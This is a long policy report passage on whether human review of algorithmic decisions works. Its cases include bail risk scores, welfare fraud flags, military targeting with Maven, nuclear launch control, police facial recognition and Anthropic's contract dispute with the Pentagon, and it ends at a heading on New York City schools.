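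Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why software should be part of the decision, given how much discretion the work needs and how trustworthy the software is. It would then test reviewers and software together, first with lay volunteers and later with real officials, and publish the results. The public or an elected body would have to approve the system before launch, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. This would be slow, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas the policies Green surveyed mostly assume that review works.

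### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Green reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduce the bias but do not remove it.

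Showing reviewers the software's reasons does not reliably help them catch its mistakes. In several of the experiments Green reviewed, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that findings on explanations conflict, but that telling people how uncertain the model is helps them spot unreliable advice. A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so reviewers can't use fluency to tell whether an answer is right.

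### Selective agreement

Reviewers may also accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. From each of twelve pairs of applicants, the professionals chose one to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how the applicants they chose had performed. One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third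 group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often. They also often overrode the advice, choosing the applicant a model clearly preferred only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. The generic model still changed who got chosen, because people using it favoured men while those deciding alone favoured women. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

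In earlier experiments that Gaudeul and colleagues cite, participants assessed teachers using a prediction of performance that other evidence contradicted. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The same researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal and did not find this pattern. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

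Dutch police officers, however, did follow advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, some with explanations and some without. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that officers trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition, and that explanations made no difference. Officers like these may catch a faulty recommendation that strikes them as odd, but they will not catch one that repeats a mistake they would have made themselves. A fair system will also do little to correct their prejudices.

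When reviewers agree with recommendations selectively, people with the same score can be treated unequally. The economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where officials added recommendations to the risk scores that judges saw. Among defendants with identical scores, lenient recommendations widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants received lenient bail. This happened because some judges followed the recommendations more than others, which an audit of the software alone would have missed.

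### What happens when judges overrule a risk score

Bail offers unusually good evidence because researchers can later check whether the people judges release miss court or get arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyses 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overruled about 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent of all recommendations.

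A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

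On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

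A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reached a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Chance decided whether the judge in each case saw a recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who did not see the recommendation made a different decision from it in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing it made judges agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but their decisions became no more accurate. If the tool had decided alone, it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have gone on to commit a crime than the judges did. A large language model tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judges.

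The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Angelova and her coauthors held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County result also depended on the tool's threshold, which was harsh. A tool can rank people well and still recommend jailing too many of them, and a judge who often overrules such a tool does some good. The studies also involved different algorithms, courts and judges. An agency can't learn from either result how its own staff will perform with its own software, which supports Green's demand for a test in each setting.

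### Too little time, no power to refuse, and blame

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the person sued has usually not responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. An average case has about 55 pages, which leaves just over four seconds a page. Trained law students who rechecked 188 cases took 14 minutes on each. They found that the court should have refused 4 percent of the judgments it had granted and reduced the amount in another 10 percent. No algorithm was involved in these errors. If such an office adds software but no staff, its reviewers have to check the software's output in the same four minutes.

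Some reviewers have enough time but little practical power to refuse. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted better guidance on when to overrule the software. Some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, like those of most of the bail judges, but it also means that disagreeing takes half an hour when agreeing takes one click. Where managers also set targets for cases closed, officials may hardly ever use their legal right to refuse.

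Review can also move blame from the people who chose a system to those who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The technology's suppliers blamed the officers, and the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and Green argues that the chief and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility.

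Reviewers who expect blame may protect themselves instead of reviewing more carefully. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Detaining a harmless defendant on the algorithm's advice is unlikely to bring a judge bad press.

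### The fraud example after review

In the earlier example, a system flagged 5,750 benefit claimants for fraud, of whom 4,950 were honest. Suppose officials review every flag and clear 70 percent of the honest claimants, or 3,465 people. The other 1,485 still stand accused. Even if the officials never clear a fraudster by mistake, 65 percent of the remaining accusations are false. For nine in ten accusations to be correct, they would have to clear about 98 percent of the honest claimants.

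The review takes about 958 hours at ten minutes a file, or nearly six months of full-time work for one official. It would take 383 hours at the four minutes available in Los Angeles. If each file got an hour, which is long enough to phone the claimant and ask for payslips, it would take 5,750 hours.

Now suppose an official clears 70 percent of the files without opening any. He also clears 70 percent of the honest claimants, but he clears 560 of the 800 fraudsters too. Of the people he leaves accused, 86 percent are honest, the same share as before the review.

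| Review | Honest people still accused | Fraudsters still accused | Share of accusations that are false | Flags overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 800 | 86% | 0% |
| Careful: clears 70% of the honest and no fraudsters | 1,485 | 800 | 65% | 60% |
| Random: clears 70% of everyone | 1,485 | 240 | 86% | 70% |

### When review does help

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court. It uses language models to check each legal requirement and highlights the passages it relied on in the original documents. They tested it on 66 law students, who had more time than court staff do. With the assistant, the students were 6 percent more accurate on the average requirement and nearly 26 percent faster. The gains were largest on tasks that required a long search through documents, where the students made up to 62 percent fewer errors. They could verify a recommendation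 in seconds by reading a highlighted line. A fraud score can't be checked this way because it is a probability based on what other claimants did.

The assistant's accuracy also matters. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were right. An agency that runs a similar trial should report separately how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong, since average accuracy can hide those cases.

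Reviewers add most when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, staff who screened reports of child neglect overruled many of the algorithm's errors, according to an evaluation that Green cites. The best bail judges also used facts that the score left out. An official who sees only the score and the data behind it can add less, so a welfare office might have reviewers telephone claimants rather than reread their files.

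Agencies can also have an official reach a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, an order in which people did better in some experiments. This takes longer, but it makes the official think about the case and records what she would have decided alone. She also needs to find out later whether she was right, which the recruiters and bankers in the European study said they rarely did.

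### What an auditor can measure

The share of proposals that reviewers overrule is the easiest figure to collect, but managers often misread it. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers aren't checking the proposals or that the software is very good. A high rate proves little, as the lazy official shows, and good and bad bail judges overruled proposals at similar rates. The figure is more useful when an auditor breaks it down by group and by reviewer. If officials clear 60 percent of flagged citizens but 35 percent of flagged migrants with comparable files, the auditor has grounds to look for selective agreement. Large differences between reviewers with similar caseloads are also worth investigating.

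An auditor can measure reviewers' skill directly by adding files with known answers to the normal queue, without telling reviewers which ones, and removing them before they affect anyone. Some files should involve honest claimants whom the system has flagged, and others proven fraudsters, or a reviewer could score perfectly by clearing everybody. If reviewers clear 70 of 100 planted honest claimants, their true rate of clearing such claimants is probably between about 60 and 79 percent. With only ten files per reviewer, the auditor could judge the team but not compare its members. The planted files should resemble the system's real mistakes, such as income that an employer reported for the wrong weeks, because reviewers may be good at catching some errors but miss others.

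Computer logs can show how many minutes a reviewer spent on a file and whether she opened the evidence or only the summary. To judge whether that time was enough, the auditor needs a benchmark, such as the 14 minutes that careful checking took in Los Angeles. Average times may not reveal a day when someone approved 200 files in the last hour. A long time also doesn't prove that a reviewer checked the file, since she may have left it open while doing something else.

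None of these measurements shows how many finished decisions were wrong. To find out, the agency has to repeat the blind recheck from the testing stage on a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. When Michigan reviewed unappealed fraud findings, it found many that its investigators had got wrong.

### Whether poor review is better than none

Even the lazy official spares 3,465 honest people. If the agency is going to use the system regardless, most of those people would prefer his review to no review.

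But the promise of review often decides whether an agency uses the system at all. A legislature that would never let software accuse 4,950 honest people may agree to its use once told that officials will check every case. If the agency would not have used the software without that promise, the 3,465 people cleared by review should not be counted as saved from a false accusation. Review has helped expose the other 1,485 to one, and that number should be compared with how many people officials wrongly accused before. Green argues that human oversight policies in general give legislators a false sense of security.

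Review can also make individual decisions worse. The fraud reviewers can only drop an accusation, so at worst they waste time and clear some fraudsters. Bail judges can overrule the algorithm in either direction, and they jailed some defendants whom it would have released. An agency that doubts its reviewers' judgement could let them change a result on their own only in the claimant's favour, and send any harsher change to a second official. It could also flag fewer people, so that reviewers have more time for each case. The 958 hours needed for a quick look at 5,750 files would be enough to investigate 958 files properly for an hour each.

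In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it failing to prevent harm or adding to it. The alternative depends on the task. Green would let the software decide most cases if the work needs little discretion and the software has proved trustworthy, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. He would leave the work entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable. Fraud belongs in the second group if officials have to judge whether a claimant meant to cheat, and a system should not advise them if 86 percent of its flags are wrong.

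## Setting limits on force, surveillance and nuclear launch

Armed forces and police, like welfare offices, say that a person stays in charge when they use AI, but they seldom define what that person must do. Campaigners most often want to rule out the use of AI for nuclear launch, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes nuclear launch among its examples. The table shows how far agreement had progressed by December 2026.

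| Use | What has been agreed | In what form | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | A person controls the decision | A US–Chinese affirmation and a US statement of policy | The role of AI in warnings and advice |
| Autonomous weapons | Experts will draft a text by the end of 2028 | A decision of a UN conference | Whether the text will bind anyone, and how much control people must keep |
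| Major military operations | A person is involved | A US minister's spoken account | What "major" and "involved" mean |
| AI that proposes targets | Nothing specific, though the laws of war apply | None | How carefully a person must check each target |
| Police facial recognition | Different limits in different places | City and state laws, EU law, a court settlement | Whether police may rely on someone else's system |

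### Nuclear launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told journalists that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

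The commitment is one sentence in a meeting summary, with no definitions or inspections, and either country could abandon it without notice. It also covers only the decision to launch. A president who hears that missiles are coming may have a few minutes to respond and must rely on the warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If software had vetted the alarm in his place and passed it on, Soviet leaders could have kept full control over the decision and still acted on an error.

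Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that the Biden administration wanted a person "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on using nuclear weapons. In December 2024, the US Congress included a policy statement, with no penalty attached, in the annual defence act. It says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A stricter 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

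Agreement came easily here because neither side had to give anything up. Sullivan said that neither country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Leaders also have their own reasons to keep this power, regardless of what their rivals do. Some strategists have still argued for automation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin warned that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested a system that would order retaliation automatically. The Soviet Union had built something close to this in the 1980s, called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. Because people staffed the bunker, even Perimeter might have met a loose definition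 of human control.

### What "meaningful human control" requires

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The British group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 for what such weapons might lack. No treaty defines the term, but most accounts require the weapon's user to understand how it will behave, know enough about the place and the likely targets to judge whether an attack is lawful, be able to intervene in time, and be accountable for the result.

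Some existing weapons come close to meeting these conditions even though nobody approves each target. A warship's defensive gun can shoot down incoming missiles by itself, but the crew switches it on for a short period, in a known stretch of sea, against objects that are almost never civilian. A drone that searches a city for armed men also selects its own targets, but its operator cannot know whether it will find a fighter or a farmer with a hunting rifle.

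In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed rules based on this difference. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These weapons could be used only where civilians are absent, and only under the supervision of someone who can switch them off. It is easier to check whether most of these limits were followed than whether a commander's control was "meaningful".

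The Pentagon uses a looser standard. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise when deciding to deploy the weapon. The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon, though many new ones need approval from senior officials.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without authorising negotiations on one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

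The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 parties can block the others. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia disrupted the opening with a dispute over observers' rights. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The parties eventually told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss chair's government called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

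Russia argues that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty, led by seven states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, answer that these rules were not written for automated targeting decisions. For example, the rules leave open how well a commander must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour and how long it may search for targets unsupervised. A treaty could settle these questions without changing the underlying principles.

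Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of governments that favour, or are open to, a binding text. These governments could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, but it made the mines harder to trade and justify. Without the major powers, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less effect than the mine treaty did, because an army can fight in much the same way without anti-personnel mines, while some officers expect autonomy to decide who wins.

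### The Shenzhen summit

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent used the Trump administration's term for AI, "SI", which stands for super intelligence.

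Bessent described the agreement in three different ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that neither side would launch a major operation "without a human being involved". The first version would require a human to be involved in choosing every target, while under the last a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of individual attacks to machines.

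No written statement from the talks records the agreement, according to Voice of America. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), quotes broader wording from a Chinese account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

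An earlier summit, in Washington in September, produced more concrete results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If one side's autonomous drone strayed into the other's airspace, a working telephone line might prevent a battle, even if the two governments had never agreed on what human control means.

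### Maven and the Minab school strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI. It now combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, identifies possible targets and helps staff prepare strikes. Google worked on it until 2018, when employees protested, and Palantir took over. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a permanent programme. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay by Brian Hudson.

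On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, as Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

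There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missile, though it has not formally accepted responsibility. The missile was a Tomahawk, which no other country in that war uses. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". Lotz (2026) explains in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the UN mission considered the strike an indiscriminate attack because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's.

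The account of what went wrong in the strike on an Iranian school rests mainly on officials who described an unpublished Pentagon review to Bloomberg. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, retells their account under a headline that overstates AI's role, since the officials listed it as one of several causes. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Builders had walled it off by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main target database. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, the regional command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the site.

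American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff reportedly spent minutes on work that once took hours, and some expected the software to warn them about outdated intelligence, but it did not. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the Minab site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but did not claim to have seen the inquiry.

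Whether the software was at fault is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that it was, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. This shows that such a check was feasible, but does not prove that the earlier design caused the accident. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the regional command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. An automated check could help if it uses recent images, but one that consults the same database would repeat the error.

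In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

### Whether a person who approves hundreds of targets is deciding

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If five officers had shared the approvals, with each taking 200 in a twelve-hour shift, each would have had just over three and a half minutes per target.

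That could be enough if people had made the important judgements before the approval. Analysts and lawyers may have spent weeks studying and assessing a site, so the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Commanders also decide by category, for example when they order their forces to destroy every missile launcher of a certain type.

The earlier judgement at Minab was out of date. An officer who spent an hour on the file would still have approved the strike if everything in it described a military compound. The officer would have needed evidence from outside the file, such as a recent photograph. If finding and studying one took half an hour, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a twelve-hour shift. One civilian-harm specialist could check 24 sites in a shift, and the former team of ten could check 240.

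An approver is making a real decision only if he could learn something that would change his answer, has time to look for it, and can refuse without harming his career. An armed force could test this in exercises, much as auditors plant known cases among fraud files. It could add schools and clinics to a list of military sites and count how many the approvers remove. If they remove almost none, which automation bias makes more likely, then the software or whoever compiled the list has already made the decision.

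This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers put the wrong building on a target list, and databases that should have revealed the error were out of date. Supporters of AI targeting can argue that software will compare thousands of images without getting tired, and might have caught both errors. But faster targeting multiplies whatever errors remain. If 1 percent of the sites in a database are wrong, a force that strikes 50 a day will hit a wrong one about every two days, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about ten.

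There is little evidence about which effect is larger. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and the investigation found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. But the increase cannot be attributed to the software, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year and the military does not disclose which strikes Maven supported. Maven's role is clearer in the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

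### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition compares a face in a picture with a database of known faces. Police can use it to identify someone in recorded footage or to look for wanted people in a crowd in real time. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using it. Boston, Minneapolis, Portland (Oregon) and other cities followed within two years. Supporters of the bans feared false arrests, especially of Black people, whom many early systems misidentified more often. They also did not want the police to be able to follow anyone through a city.

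Some bans on police use of facial recognition were short-lived. Virginia largely stopped local police from using it in July 2021, then let them resume a year later on several conditions, including that the software meet a minimum accuracy in federal tests. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, then allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes in 2022, after murders rose sharply. In both places, officials decided that a tool for finding violent offenders was worth some risk of error.

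Police also got round the limits. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, both of which had bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that for two years New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police department suspended the alerts. A ban that covers only a city's own software still allows such arrangements, so legislators also have to forbid officers to request or act on other people's results.

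Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom officers had wrongly arrested, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They first need independent evidence. This rule addresses false arrests but leaves the surveillance itself in place.

National governments have moved towards wider use of facial recognition. The EU restricts live identification by police but allows it for serious crimes. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force resumed after revising its policy, and in January 2026 the government announced that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise from ten to fifty. City bans do not bind US immigration agents, who can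 photograph a person in the street with a phone and search government databases for the face.

As the software becomes more accurate, the argument about false matches weakens, but the argument about surveillance strengthens because governments can more reliably track a whole population or record who attended a protest. A government that accepts the surveillance argument would have to limit even software that never made a mistake.

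### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic, an AI supplier, tried to set limits by contract where the law had none. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts, which did not allow such exceptions.

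Anthropic refused. Amodei wrote on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The department answered that it had no intention of using AI for either purpose, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

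The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard, but said its contract excluded mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

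Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. In her view, the department was free to buy from someone else but not to label a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges thought that interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war was more serious than the financial harm to one company. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled who should decide how the military uses AI.

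### A company's line or an elected government's

The case for the government starts with democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question generals and cut their budgets, but nobody elected Amodei. Aircraft manufacturers do not choose which targets air forces bomb. If each supplier set its own limits, commanders might discover mid-operation that their software will not carry out an order. A company could also change its terms for commercial reasons, or use those terms to push its own foreign policy.

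Defenders of Anthropic reply that a government has no right to a particular product on whatever terms it likes. The company barred the military only from using Claude in autonomous weapons, and the military remained free to build such weapons without it. Anthropic also knew its model's weaknesses better than the buyer did, and engineers commonly refuse to certify a product for tasks it cannot perform safely. The standard of lawful use relies on legislators having set adequate limits, but Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons or on the analysis of purchased data.

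Neither argument makes contract terms a dependable limit. The department found another supplier the same day, and a future management could drop the terms that current management defended. A supplier may also be unable to tell whether the customer complies. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike, but The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, the model had played.

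The strike would probably not have breached Anthropic's terms in any case. It was not domestic surveillance, and if Petraeus is right that a person approved it, the weapon was not fully autonomous. To cover a strike like Minab, a limit would have to specify how recent the intelligence must be and who checks it. Congress could write such a rule using classified evidence and require the Pentagon to prove that it complies, which no supplier can do. Until Congress does so, suppliers' terms and the department's own directives provide some limits, but the suppliers and the department can change them without a vote.

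## Pausing and switching off AI that a government already uses

A government can fairly easily halt a new AI tool while officials study it, because little work depends on the tool yet. Ending a system that already decides cases is harder, because claims keep arriving, the staff who used to handle them may have left, and the software may run on a supplier's computers. Since 2023, three American governments or agencies have tried halting new tools to study them.

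### Maine's halt on generative AI

On 21 June 2023 Maine told its executive agencies to stop using generative AI for at least six months. MaineIT, the state's technology office, set out the ban in *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023), which covered all state business and every device on the state network. MaineIT worried that staff would give the tools confidential data and that the technology could help attackers with phishing and malware. It cited no particular incident and wrote that the complete risk "remains unknown". Agencies could apply for waivers, and they could keep using chatbots that MaineIT had already approved.

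Maine used the halt to assess threats to security and privacy, examine bias, and review federal guidance. This work took longer than planned, so the state extended the halt by three months. In early 2024 it adopted guiding principles and rules for acceptable use. The Maine Office of Information Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* now lets employees use the technology within limits. They must check its output, and they may not enter confidential information unless the tool has passed a formal review. Governor Janet Mills set up a task force on AI in December 2024, according to the Maine AI Task Force (2025).

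In StateScoop's *Maine taps brakes on ChatGPT use*, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that much would be different after six months. He suggested letting staff use the tools as long as they kept citizens' private information out of them. Maine eventually adopted a similar policy, which suggests that it could have started with one. But a complete ban is easier to follow than a rule about which data are sensitive, and in June 2023 the state had not yet worked out such a rule for AI.

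### The Space Force's pause

On 29 September 2023, Lisa Costa, the US Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, barred its members from putting government data into web-based generative AI tools without official approval. In her memo she cited "data aggregation risks", according to Reuters' *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* (2023). Aggregation is a risk because pieces of information that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined. Stars and Stripes' *US Space Force pauses generative AI* (2023) reports that Costa was also concerned about cybersecurity and procurement rules. The pause had no end date, though her office hoped to issue guidance within 30 days.

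About 500 Space Force members had been using Ask Sage, a platform built for government work. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, complained that the Air Force had already approved it and that nobody had reported a security incident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, he also predicted that people would turn to their own devices, which would create more risk. Chaillan was defending his own product, but his point about personal devices applies to any ban of this kind, because an agency can block a website on its network and still not know what staff type into their phones.

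By June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory had released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the Air Force and Space Force. Space Force members mostly used such tools for performance reviews and other reports. The Space Force also ran a contest to find new uses for AI and worked with the Defense Department on guidelines. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops* (2025) reports that by February 2025 officials were discussing which satellite operations to automate. The force's plan for that year called for more AI literacy, according to Air University's *Space Force publishes 2025 Data AI Strategic Action Plan*. It is hard to tell whether the pause prevented a leak, but it did not turn the force against AI.

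### New York City's school moratorium

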